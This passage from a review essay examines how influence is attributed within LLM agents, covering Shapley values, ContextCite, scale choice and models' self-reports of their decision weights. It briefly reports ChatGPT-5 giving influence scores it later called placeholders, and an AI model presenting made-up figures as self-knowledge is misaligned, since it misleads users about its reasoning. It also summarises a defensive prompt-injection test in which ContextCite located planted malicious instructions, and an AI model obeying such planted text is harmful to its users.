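The third experiment added four irrelevant tools, such as an alarm and a music player, to the original three. The expected tool averaged 0.53 and the irrelevant ones averaged 0.07, and the expected tool ranked first on six of seven prompts. In the fourth experiment, which used six tools and questions from three domains, the right tool again ranked first 86% of the time.

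AgentSHAP can usually identify the main tool when a question clearly calls for one, but that isn't enough to justify percentages. The four irrelevant tools score 0.07 each, or 0.28 together, which is more than half the right tool's score. Converting the scores to shares would therefore give a good deal of credit to tools with no bearing on the question. Random variation between replies is one likely source of such scores. None of the experiments compared a score with a known correct share.

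Rerunning an agent so many times is expensive, so *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) computes a version of the Shapley value from one run, using a language model to judge which earlier contributions led to which later ones. It proves that the result equals the ordinary Shapley value under standard conditions. But the method relies on a model's judgments, while AgentSHAP relies on measured changes.

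### Shares above 100% and below zero

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five common agent components (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection), so there was no need to sample them. Most components were blocks of instructions in the prompt. The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. The outcome measure was F1, which scores from 0 to 1 how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

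The bare model scored 0.047 and the agent with all five components scored 0.210, a gain of 0.163. The table shows the exact Shapley values and two ways of converting them to percentages. The values add up to 0.164 because of rounding.

| Component | Shapley value | Share of total absolute value | Share of net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | 70% | 108% |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | 11% | 17% |
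| Reflection | +0.004 | 2% | 2% |
| Memory | −0.016 | 6% | −10% |
| Planning | −0.029 | 11% | −18% |

Liu reports the 70%, calculated by ignoring the minus signs and dividing by the sum. This makes planning and structured reasoning look equally influential, although one lowered the score on average and the other raised it. Dividing by the net gain keeps the signs and satisfies completeness, but it gives tool use more than 100% of the improvement. Shares calculated this way have no upper limit. If one factor added 50 points and another took away 49, their shares of the net effect would be 5,000% and −4,900%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two conventions give tool use 55% and 81%. A report that "tool use accounted for 70%" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the signed values and the convention.

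Adding a component with a positive Shapley value can still lower an agent's score, because the value averages the component's effects across different combinations. Structured reasoning has a value of +0.028, but adding it to an agent with only tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, while adding it to an agent with tool use, planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. In the method's favour, a formula that gives each component one fixed effect explains 92% of the variation among the 32 scores. Much of that fit must be due to tool use, since every combination with it scored at least 0.142 and none without it scored above 0.099.

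Tool use dominated partly because that component included the command for submitting a final answer. Liu warns that its value reflects both the tools and this command. The 32 scores also come from a single run of each combination. Tool use alone scored 0.284 in its single run but averaged 0.233 over ten runs. With a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the full set of components scored only 0.002 higher than tool use alone.

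The Banzhaf value, the oldest alternative to the Shapley value, averages a factor's effect over all sets of other factors with equal weight, whereas the Shapley value gives more weight to very small and very large sets. The two rules agree when there are only two factors. With more factors, the Banzhaf value can lack completeness. For Liu's five components, the Banzhaf values add up to only 0.127, which leaves 0.036 of the actual gain unassigned. *MemTrial* (2026), a study of memory in agents that manage investment portfolios, uses a measure that equals the Banzhaf value when a certain three-way interaction is negligible, and notes that the Banzhaf value is the most robust of its family to noisy measurements. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider family of rules that becomes available when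 completeness and symmetry are optional.

### Scoring memories

Several recent systems compute Shapley values for individual memories. *MemLens* (2026) describes one that shows users a value for each stored record and keeps only the valuable records. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner*, score the general rules that an agent has learned from solving illustrated science and mathematics problems. The agent attempts each training problem with different subsets of the relevant rules, and the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each rule's average value over many problems then helps decide which rules the agent sees on new problems.

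With Gemini-3-Flash, using these averages raised accuracy by 0.6, 0.7 and 2.1 percentage points on three benchmarks, compared with choosing rules by textual similarity alone. The scores can improve a ranking slightly, but they would be unreliable as shares because the method treats every untested subset as a failure. On an easy problem that the agent solves with or without help, a rule can gain or lose credit depending only on which subsets the program tested.

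A company may prefer to compute values from the ordinary log of what its agent retrieved and whether it succeeded, with no extra runs. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that this usually cannot work, because most agents retrieve a fixed number of memories for each query. Suppose an agent always retrieves two memories, and it succeeds 60% of the time when those are A and B. The log fits a 20% success rate without memories, plus 10 points from A and 30 from B. It also fits a 40% rate without memories, plus nothing from A and 20 points from B, provided that every other memory's value also falls by 10 points. A's share of the gain is 25% in the first case and zero in the second. More data cannot help, because every new episode also contains exactly two memories.

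Behnam checked 14 standard memory benchmarks in 55 configurations and found none in which any memory's value could be determined. Standard estimation software would still have returned a number for each memory. The remedy is to vary how many memories the agent retrieves, let different queries draw on the same store, and include some relevant memories that the agent has seldom retrieved. On one benchmark, this raised the share of memories whose value could be determined from 0.1% to 79.7%, but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. A tester who can delete memories and rerun the agent does not face this problem.

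### From dividing money to measuring influence

When partners divide their earnings, the money has to go to someone, and symmetry protects them from favouritism. Neither concern applies to a memory, which receives no payment and cannot be treated unfairly. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the properties that make Shapley values attractive in game theory do not make them a good measure of importance.

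Kumar and colleagues mainly criticize the additivity axiom. They point out that without it, other rules become possible, such as giving idle factors nothing and splitting the credit equally among the rest. In the refund example, that rule would give the memory and the policy line 50% each, so additivity is what moves the memory's share from 50% to 28%. They doubt that adding two games together means much, and they cite a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient".

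Additivity sometimes makes sense for an agent. If the agent can issue a full or a partial refund, the probability of any refund is the sum of two probabilities, and it would be odd if the memory's points for the total differed from the sum of its points for each kind. Kumar and colleagues concede that the equal-split rule would be useless for a model that adds up its inputs, because every active input would get the same score. They object that Shapley values are just as uninformative about models that multiply. If a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average zero, each input gets half of the result, whether the inputs are 1 and 100 or 10 and 10. A defender can answer that the equal split is correct because neither input has any effect without the other. A sceptic will say that no split is correct, as in Sober's case of genes and environment.

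A further objection concerns the averaging. The memory's 25 points are the average of its effects without and with the policy line, 9 and 42, and no experiment on this agent would show a change of 25. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) defends Shapley values as answers to a contrastive question, which is why the model produced this output rather than the output for a stated reference case. On that reading, the two values together explain why the probability is 0.917 rather than 0.01. Kumar and colleagues accept that people explain things by contrast, but say that people choose the contrasts that matter to them, and see no clear reason to average over all of them. Someone deciding whether to delete the memory from the current prompt needs the 42, because that prompt includes the policy line.

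Averaging over other cases can also distort rankings. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant if it appears in none of the minimal rules that explain a prediction. The paper proves that irrelevant features can get higher Shapley values than relevant ones in some yes-or-no functions, whatever the number of inputs. This is consistent with the null player axiom, which guarantees a value of zero only for features that make no difference in any combination.

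### Copies, fragments and groups

Symmetry treats the items on the analyst's list as equals, so the shares depend on how the analyst drew up the list. Kumar and colleagues show this with a duplicated feature. Suppose someone saves the refund memory twice, and the agent behaves exactly as it did with one copy. The policy line now comes after at least one copy of the memory in two-thirds of the orderings of the three factors, up from half with one copy, so it is credited with the joint effect more often. Its share rises to 78%, and the two copies get 11% each.

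Dividing the memory into parts can have the opposite effect. Suppose the analyst lists the memory's two sentences separately, and neither has any effect without the other. The policy line now gets credit for the joint effect only when it comes last, which happens in a third of the orders.

| How the analyst lists the memory | Memory's total share | Policy line's share |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | 28% | 72% |
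| Two copies, either of which is enough | 22% | 78% |
| Two sentences, both of which are needed | 34% | 66% |

The memory's total share falls towards 10% as the list includes more copies and rises towards 46% as it includes more necessary parts. These limits are the attribution bounds from the previous section. An analyst who follows all four axioms can therefore move the memory's share across nearly the whole disputed range by changing the list, while the agent's behaviour stays the same.

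The effect is large in real data too. If we treat Liu's other four components as a single package of instructions, tool use's share of the net gain rises from 108% to 129%, and the four components' combined share falls from −8% to −29%. Researchers do not agree on the right level of detail for agents. *SkillShapley* (2026), for instance, scores the individual steps of a written procedure, while earlier work treated each procedure as one unit.

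One reply is to give up strict symmetry. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye, Feige and Rowat to average only over orders that fit what the analyst knows about causes. If the second memory is a copy of the first, the original always comes before it, so the copy gets nothing. Kumar and colleagues say that the other shares then return to their old values, but this happens only if the analyst weights the three remaining orders so that the original memory and the policy line each come first half the time. With equal weights, the original memory gets 22%, not 28%. Kumar and colleagues see the method's sensitivity to prior knowledge as a serious limitation. This objection is weaker for agents whose memory store records which entry came first, but it applies fully to two memories that merely resemble each other.

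Another reply is to merge factors before dividing credit. Behnam's method treats memories that the agent always retrieved together as one unit, because at most their combined value can be determined from a log. On one set of 992 memories, merging left 869 units and raised the proportion with a determinable value from 81.5% to 99.2%. However, the merging rule uses only retrieval histories. It joins unrelated memories with the same history, and it keeps near-duplicates separate if the agent retrieved them on different occasions. Those near-duplicates can still change the shares of other memories.

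## The case for scores that predict what removal would do

Many researchers who study language models want influence scores that an experiment can check. In their view, a score is meaningful if it predicts how the output changes when someone removes the factor, and it doesn't have to match a true share of the influence. The Shapley value assigns 25 points to the refund agent's memory, but no single experiment on the agent would show that number. By this standard, if deleting the memory lowers the probability of a refund by 42 points, the right score for that deletion is 42, not 25.

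The approach grew out of research on which training examples made a model behave as it does. In *Data Attribution*, Cherian separates predictive methods from game-theoretic ones such as Shapley values and from corroborative ones such as citations. *MAGIC* (2025) describes the predictive goal as estimating how adding or removing a given set of training examples would affect a model's predictions. Checking such an estimate requires retraining the model without those examples, which takes a lot of compute. A score for a sentence in a prompt is easier to check, because the same model only has to be rerun with the sentence deleted.

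### Leave-one-out effects

The simplest predictive score is the *leave-one-out effect*, the change in the outcome measure when someone removes one factor and keeps the rest. For the refund agent with both factors in its prompt, these effects equal Northcott's strengths: 42 points for the memory and 82 for the policy line, together 136% of the total effect. On the predictive view, this excess is harmless as long as nobody adds the two figures, because each correctly predicts the result of one deletion. Their sum wrongly predicts that deleting both factors would lower the probability by 123 points, to below zero, when it actually falls by 91.

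When factors are redundant, the sum instead underestimates their joint effect. In the *MeClear* example, two memories contain the same bad advice, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. The sum therefore predicts no change from deleting both, but doing so would raise the agent's success rate by 40 points.

Completeness can therefore be read as requiring scores to correctly predict the effect of removing everything. Shapley values always do this, but they can mispredict the effect of removing a single item, as they do for the refund memory.

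Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *AttriBoT*, call leave-one-out a principled measure but warn that it can take a prohibitive amount of compute for large models, since every part of the prompt needs its own run. *AttriBoT* and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) are both about approximating it with less compute.

### How ContextCite works

A prompt with 100 sentences has 100 leave-one-out effects, but they don't tell a tester what happens when several sentences go at once. ContextCite, the 2024 method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, looks for one score per sentence that predicts the effect of removing any combination. It adapts a technique from *Datamodels* (2022), which trained classifiers on random subsets of their training data and fitted a linear formula to the results. ContextCite works as follows:

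1. The program divides the context into *sources*, usually sentences, and keeps the model's original reply.
2. It creates shortened versions of the context at random, keeping each source with a probability of one half.
3. For each version, it calculates how likely the model would be to write the original reply word for word. The model doesn't write anything new. The program only reads off the probability of each successive piece of the old reply and multiplies them.
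4. It converts these probabilities to log-odds and fits a linear formula to them:

   log-odds of the reply ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x₁ is 1 if the first source is present and 0 if it is absent, and the other variables, up to x_d, work the same way for the other sources. The constant b is the estimate for an empty context. The method reports the weights w₁ to w_d as the scores.

The program can also score a single sentence of the reply by measuring its probability given the earlier part of the reply. Suppose the context gives a man's year of birth, and the model writes that he was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The program may find no source for the second sentence, because the model can calculate his age from the first.

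In one example, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite used 32 shortened versions of that context. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and removing both lowered the answer's log-odds by nearly the sum of their separate effects.

Thirty-two measurements can't normally determine 98 weights. ContextCite gets around this with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This works if only a few sources matter, in which case the number of measurements needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that few sources usually do matter. They counted a source as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two. 95% of statements had at most 11 relevant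 sources when the model was summarising news, and at most 6 when it was answering questions from Wikipedia articles.

An agent's decision may depend on more of its context than an answer about an article does. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to agent conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 removals. It notes that these measurements could not determine all the weights, so the method returned only a few nonzero scores. The penalty also affects percentages, because it shrinks the weights and sets the weakest to zero. A sentence with a small real effect can therefore receive 0%, leaving the full 100% to be divided among the others.

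The method also needs the model's probabilities, which are not available for some closed models, according to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a post on interpreting models from their inputs and outputs. A tester can still estimate the probability of a refund by running the agent many times and counting refunds, but then every version of the prompt requires many runs.

### Two tests of the scores

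Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two tests. The first, the *top-k log-probability drop*, removes the k sources with the highest scores and measures how far the logarithm of the reply's probability falls. The drop should be large if a method has found the sources that matter. In the refund example with k = 1, a method that ranks the policy line first gets a drop of 2.2, because removing that line lowers the probability from 0.917 to 0.10. A method that ranks the memory first gets a drop of 0.6.

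The second test is the *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS, which comes from the training-data study *TRAK* (2023). The tester removes random sets of sources and, for each removal, uses the sum of the remaining sources' scores as the prediction. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities of the reply after the removals, so it is 1 if the scores put all the removals in the right order and about 0 if the order is no better than chance.

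The main experiments used two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA (questions about a whole Wikipedia article), HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail (news summaries). Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out effects and with scores based on the model's attention, its gradients (how sensitive the reply is to small changes in the input) and similarity of meaning. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat all of these on both tests, and more removals, up to 256, could improve it further. The attention-based scores came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

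Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) repeated the LDS test in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. On Llama-3-8B, ContextCite scored 0.97 for TyDi QA, 0.87 for HotpotQA and 0.94 for CNN DailyMail. On the larger Qwen3-32B, the scores were 0.90, 0.77 and 0.85. The HotpotQA score was lowest for both models, perhaps because its questions require the model to combine facts, which makes interactions between sentences more likely.

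Trinh and colleagues object that both tests measure the effects of removal and therefore favour methods built on removal. On the predictive view, this is not a flaw, because the scores are meant to predict those effects. But it limits what a high LDS can prove. For example, it can't show that a sentence supports the reply, because a model that learned the fact in training may give the same answer without the sentence.

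ContextCite has also passed a test with a known right answer, in which Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in documents for it to find. One type of attack changed Llama-3-8B's reply in 91 of 100 attempts, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of those 91. On a small set of handwritten attacks against Phi-3-mini, it ranked the planted text first 90% of the time and always in the top three. In one of its failures, the attack had changed only a detail of the reply. This is good evidence that ContextCite can identify a dominant cause, but the experiment had no correct percentage to compare its scores with.

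### Why a high LDS cannot justify a percentage

The LDS depends only on order, and many different percentages can produce the same order. The refund agent is least likely to give a refund when its prompt contains neither factor, more likely with only the memory, more likely still with only the policy line, and most likely with both. Scores of 1 for the memory and 99 for the policy line put these four prompts in the right order, and so do scores of 49 and 51. Both pairs get a perfect LDS of 1, although one gives the memory 1% of the credit and the other 49%. With more factors, there are more combinations to order, so the percentages can vary less without changing the order, but the LDS still doesn't check the size of an effect.

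Exact Shapley values can even fail the test completely. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a case with four groups of training data, in which a model succeeds only if it has at least one group from each of two pairs. A refund agent could have the same structure if it needs one of two documents to prove the purchase and one of two photographs to prove the damage. By symmetry, each item has a Shapley value of 1/4, so any two items add up to 1/2. The Shapley values therefore predict the same result for all six possible pairs, but the four pairs with one document and one photograph are enough for a refund and the other two are not.

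The same paper measured this loss in retraining experiments with eight groups of data. A formula that allowed for interactions between groups predicted the order of the results with a correlation of 0.738. When the researchers reduced the formula to one Shapley value per group and added those values up, the correlation fell to 0.386, because the joint effects in the formula could not be represented by eight separate scores.

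Shapley values and ContextCite scores are closely related. Kernel SHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values, fits a linear formula to random removals, as ContextCite does. Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to versions that keep almost everything or almost nothing, while ContextCite weights all combinations equally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite's method identified sentences with more influence, especially when there were few random removals.

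To test the size of the scores, an analyst needs a measure such as R², the fraction of the variation in the actual results that the formula predicts. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a formula that does no better than always guessing the average. The results should come from removals that the analyst did not use to fit the formula. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) tested formulas this way in *SPEX*, using 10,000 random removals per text.

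### One agent on three scales

Testing the size of an influence also requires choosing a scale. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines interaction separately for log-probabilities and log-odds, because two causes can interact on one scale but not the other. The refund agent shows how much the results can differ between scales.

The memory multiplies the agent's odds of giving a refund by 11, and the policy line multiplies them by 99, whether or not the other is present. In log-odds, the memory adds ln 11 (2.40) and the policy line adds ln 99 (4.60). Because there is no joint effect to divide, their shares are 34% and 66% whether the analyst uses separate effects, leave-one-out effects or Shapley values.

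The table compares this with two other scales. Log-probability is the scale of the top-k test. The last column gives the memory's attribution bounds.

| Scale | Memory's leave-one-out effect | Policy line's leave-one-out effect | Sum | Possible shares for the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 46% | 90% | 136% | 10% to 46% |
| Log-odds | 34% | 66% | 100% | 34% |
| Log-probability | 13% | 49% | 62% | 13% to 51% |

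On the probability scale, the factors appear to reinforce each other, because their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. On the log-probability scale, they appear partly redundant. The memory multiplies a probability of 0.01 by ten, but it can't multiply a probability of 0.50 by more than two, because probabilities can't exceed 1. On the log-odds scale, the factors act independently. The agent is the same in all three rows, so a claim that the two factors interact describes the agent only if the scale is specified.

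The choice of scale also affects how much one factor's score depends on the other factors. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that, in a model whose log-odds are a simple sum, a feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature when measured in log-odds, but on all the features when measured in probability. Suppose the company strengthens the policy line so that it produces a refund 90% of the time by itself. The memory still multiplies the odds by 11, which raises the probability to 99%. Its leave-one-out effect is now 9 points instead of 42, although the memory and the way the agent responds to it have not changed.

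An analyst who uses log-odds still has to decide whether to convert probabilities before or after averaging them. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the log-odds of an average probability can differ from the average of the log-odds. If an agent's log-odds of a refund are 0 for one complaint and 4 for another, their average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, but the average of the two probabilities is 74%. Factors that act independently on each complaint can therefore appear to interact if the analyst averages the probabilities across complaints and then converts to log-odds.

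### Is the choice of log-odds arbitrary?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose log-odds because an unlimited scale suits linear regression. A critic can reply that this is a matter of convenience and unrelated to influence. Deleting the memory would prevent about 417 refunds over 1,000 complaints like this one, and a manager who wants to cut refund costs needs that number. A factor that raises the probability of a refund from 0.01% to 0.11% has the same effect in log-odds as the memory, but it would add only one refund per 1,000 complaints.

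Defenders of the method can answer that the choice between adding effects in log-odds and adding them in probability can be tested. Suppose a tester has measured only the first three rows of the refund table. If effects add in log-odds, the fourth row should have odds of 1:99 multiplied by 11 and by 99, which is 11:1, or a probability of 0.917. If effects add in probability, it should be 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.59. The agent's actual probability is 0.917. The log-odds formula correctly predicted a result that could have proved it wrong, so it has captured something about how the agent responds.

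This answer is persuasive only if the analyst chose the scale before seeing the result. When two factors both always raise the probability, an analyst can always fit the four known probabilities perfectly by stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others until the effects add exactly. With ten factors there are 1,024 combinations and still only one scale to adjust, so a good fit is much harder to arrange. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend that users hold back a few removals and check the predictions against them before trusting the scores. They suggest the LDS as one way to do this, but it can't help with the choice of scale, because converting probabilities to log-odds never changes their order and so leaves the LDS the same.

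The test can show that one number per factor is enough to predict the agent's behaviour on a given scale, but not that everyone should care about that scale. The manager can use the log-odds formula to predict probabilities and then convert them into refunds, but she has no reason to treat 34% as the memory's share of the cost.

### When a fit supports a percentage

If a linear formula for the log-odds predicts new removals almost perfectly, its percentages have a clear meaning. A score of 34% for the refund memory means that removing it reverses 34% of the total change in log-odds, whether or not the policy line is still there. A reader can check that claim. Because there are no joint effects to divide, every rule for dividing them gives the same percentages.

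When the fit is poor, a weight is only an average over the combinations the program tried. In a linear formula fitted to the refund agent on the probability scale, the memory's weight is 25 points if the program keeps each factor half the time. If it keeps each factor 90% of the time, the policy line is usually present and the weight is 38 points. If it keeps each factor 10% of the time, the weight is 12 points. In log-odds, the weight is 2.40 at all three rates. *Datamodels* reports that the most useful rate varies between settings, so an analyst with a poor fit would also have to defend the choice of rate.

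Even a good fit may not be enough. When each factor is present half the time, the linear formula explains 95% of the variation in the refund agent's four probabilities. But it predicts that deleting the memory from the full prompt will lower the probability by 25 percentage points, when the actual drop is 42, and it gives the agent with neither factor a probability of −7%. The remaining 5% of the variation comes from the interaction between the factors, which is large enough that the memory's share could be anywhere between 10% and 46%.

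For real language models, the fit is often worse. Kang and colleagues give the example of a film review that says "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, but don't show that the two words make the review positive only as a pair. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested linear fits on film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images. With more removals, the linear formula's R² rose and then levelled off. A method that also modelled interactions was about 15% to 25% more accurate on average. According to Butler and colleagues, standard Shapley-based scores can have an R² below zero on such tests, which is worse than guessing the average every time.

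How well ContextCite's scores predict the effect of removal seems to depend on how finely the text is divided into sources. On DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting and arithmetic, the LDS was lower when Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words as sources instead of sentences. They suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, or that words depend on one another more than sentences do. They also expect the linear formula to fail when several sources contain the same information. This is likely to happen in agents that store a new memory after each similar case.

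An analyst who has measured the effect of a removal can avoid most of these difficulties by reporting it directly: "Deleting the memory lowers the probability of a refund from 92% to 50%." This statement includes the scale and the comparison, and it remains true even if a linear formula fits badly. It also shows that the effect is large, which "34%" does not. If the log-odds formula has passed its tests, the analyst can add that the memory multiplies the odds of a refund by 11. Readers can then predict the memory's effect in prompts that nobody has tried. For instance, if a new policy line by itself gave refund odds of 1:4, adding the memory should raise them to 11:4, a probability of 73%. Readers couldn't make that prediction from the 34%, because the memory's share would change with the new policy line even if its effect on the odds stayed the same.

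## Whether an agent can report its own weights

Removal scores require rerunning the agent. It is easier to ask the agent how much each consideration counted, and most influence percentages probably come from doing this. But the answer may not describe anything the agent did. For example, ChatGPT-5 gave Teofili and colleagues scores that it later called placeholders. A self-reported weight can still be right or wrong if the agent's decisions follow a rule that has real weights.

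### Weights that a report can match

Suppose a decision maker scores each option by multiplying its attributes by fixed weights and adding up the results. The weights are then facts about how it decides. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, used a rule of this kind to teach students how to price imaginary diamonds:

price = 500 + 200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carat

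Each attribute had a rating from 0 to 10, and every price included a small random error. The four weights add up to 750, so carat has 53% of the total weight, cut 27%, clarity 13% and colour 7%. Someone who prices diamonds by this rule would be right to say that carat counts for about half.

An analyst can recover such weights from the judgments alone, using regression to find the weights that reproduce them best. For choices between two options, A and B, the usual method is logistic regression, which fits the formula

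log-odds of choosing A = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

where a₁ and b₁ are the two options' values on the first attribute. If someone keeps giving up floor space for a quieter home, quiet gets a larger weight than space. The attributes have to vary separately for this to work. If every prompt that contained the refund memory also contained the policy line, no regression could tell their weights apart.

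The refund agent follows a rule of this form in log-odds, so if it told a user that the memory counted for 34% and the policy line for 66%, it would describe its behaviour correctly on that scale.

### What people know about their own weights

Psychologists have long compared the weights people state with the weights that regression recovers from their judgments. According to John and Edwards, the literature up to Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review suggested that stated weights were usually poor. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson argued more broadly that people often cannot say what influenced them, even in simple choices such as which socks to buy.

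John and Edwards disputed this view with experiments on diamond pricing. They taught each of 17 people one of three pricing rules through 100 rounds of guessing a price and seeing the correct one, then asked how important each attribute was. Prices calculated from the stated weights corresponded closely to prices calculated from the true ones. That is a lenient test of the weights, because in the first experiment a person who looked only at carat, one of the four attributes, would still have achieved a correlation of 0.84 with the correct prices. Stated weights also predicted the nine students' later guesses less well than regression weights did (median correlations of 0.70 and 0.80). Three of the nine students gave weights that did not fit the way they were pricing diamonds at the time.

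Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, gave British general practitioners descriptions of hypothetical patients and fitted a separate regression to each doctor's decisions. On average, only four of the twelve or thirteen pieces of information influenced a doctor. The doctors' stated weights matched the fitted ones moderately well, but they overrated certain items. Their stated weights corresponded more closely to the information they chose to look at than to the information that changed their decisions. An agent could make the same mistake by giving weight to every document it opened. When percentages have to add up to 100, any weight given to an unused document reduces the share left for the documents that influenced the decision.

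Newer work has found self-reports to be more accurate. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that earlier researchers wrongly assumed that everyone decides by a weighted sum. In their experiments, people made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported their weights. Only 40% used a full weighted sum, while the others used shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute. When the analysis allowed for these shortcuts, the average correlations between stated and fitted weights were 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Excluding people who used one attribute, whose weights were easy to report, lowered these figures only slightly. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44.

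Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to work out the weights. The observers were less accurate than the people who had chosen, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people knew something about their choices that observers did not learn from the choices alone.

*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) uses the question closest to a percentage influence claim. Participants chose among homes, then stated what percentage of their decision process each attribute accounted for, with the percentages totaling 100. The instructions told them to recall the weights they had used, not to say how important the attributes were. Users who question an agent often blur this distinction. For example, "How important is company policy?" invites a statement of principle rather than a report of how much the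 policy line counted in the decision.

Rakow (2014) points out in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that the researcher in all these studies compares two reconstructions, one from the person's choices and one from the person's description. A mismatch can therefore come from an error in either. A stable report can also be inaccurate. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a 2026 study of what people reward in AI responses, found that the reasons people gave were far more reproducible than the weights estimated from their choices. Similarly, an agent that gives the same percentages ten times in a row has shown only that its answer is consistent.

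### Models with known weights

With an ordinary agent nobody knows the true weights in advance. Plunkett and colleagues got around this by putting random weights into two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers invented 100 decision makers, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. Each kind of choice had five attributes, and each attribute got a random weight between −100 and +100.
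2. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The examples showed the two options and the preferred one, but never the weights.
3. They had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models had learned. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.
4. In separate conversations, they told the models to consider a choice and report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They did this ten times per character and averaged the answers.

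The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could not have produced this match, because a random character is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. When Plunkett and colleagues asked the models the same questions before any fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. The models also could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because no conversation contained both choices and reports.

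Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report their weights more accurately. They gave the models the correct weights for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the 0.80 that the paper cites as the highest found for people.

The training also improved reports about choices that the researchers had not shaped. For 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, the models relied on their existing ideas of what the character would want. The correlation between reported and used weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result for random weights, because a model can predict what Valjean would like and use that prediction both to choose and to report.

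These correlations are too low to support precise percentages. At 0.54, the reports account for only 29% of the variation in the weights, and at 0.74 for 55%, though errors in the estimated weights may make the reports look somewhat worse than they are. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the reported percentages are right. Suppose a model uses weights of 0, 20 and 80 but reports 20, 28 and 52. The correlation is 1 because each reported weight equals 20 plus 0.4 times the real one. But the model has reported 20% for an attribute that had no influence and understated the most influential one by 28 points.

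### Accurate choices with inaccurate reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models, whose internals researchers can inspect. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 characters with random weights. All five learned to choose according to those weights, with correlations of about 0.9 between the intended weights and the ones they used. Only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new weights. Reports from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were negatively correlated with the weights those models used, so a user would have done better to ignore them.

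In a better-tuned version of the largest model, accurate reports appeared late in training. After 1,000 training steps, its choices matched the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training included no reports. Gemma-4, another family of open models, did not show this delay, but in the runs Atkinson and colleagues sampled, only the 31-billion-parameter version combined accurate choices with accurate reports. An agent that chooses accurately may therefore still be unable to describe its own weights, and the results of testing its reports may no longer apply after further training.

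Atkinson and colleagues also looked for an internal difference between models that report their weights accurately and models that don't. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In the accurate version of the largest Qwen3 model, the learned preferences took effect five or six layers earlier than in the inaccurate version, perhaps early enough for the parts of the model that put information into words to use them. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a smaller model's 40 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate.

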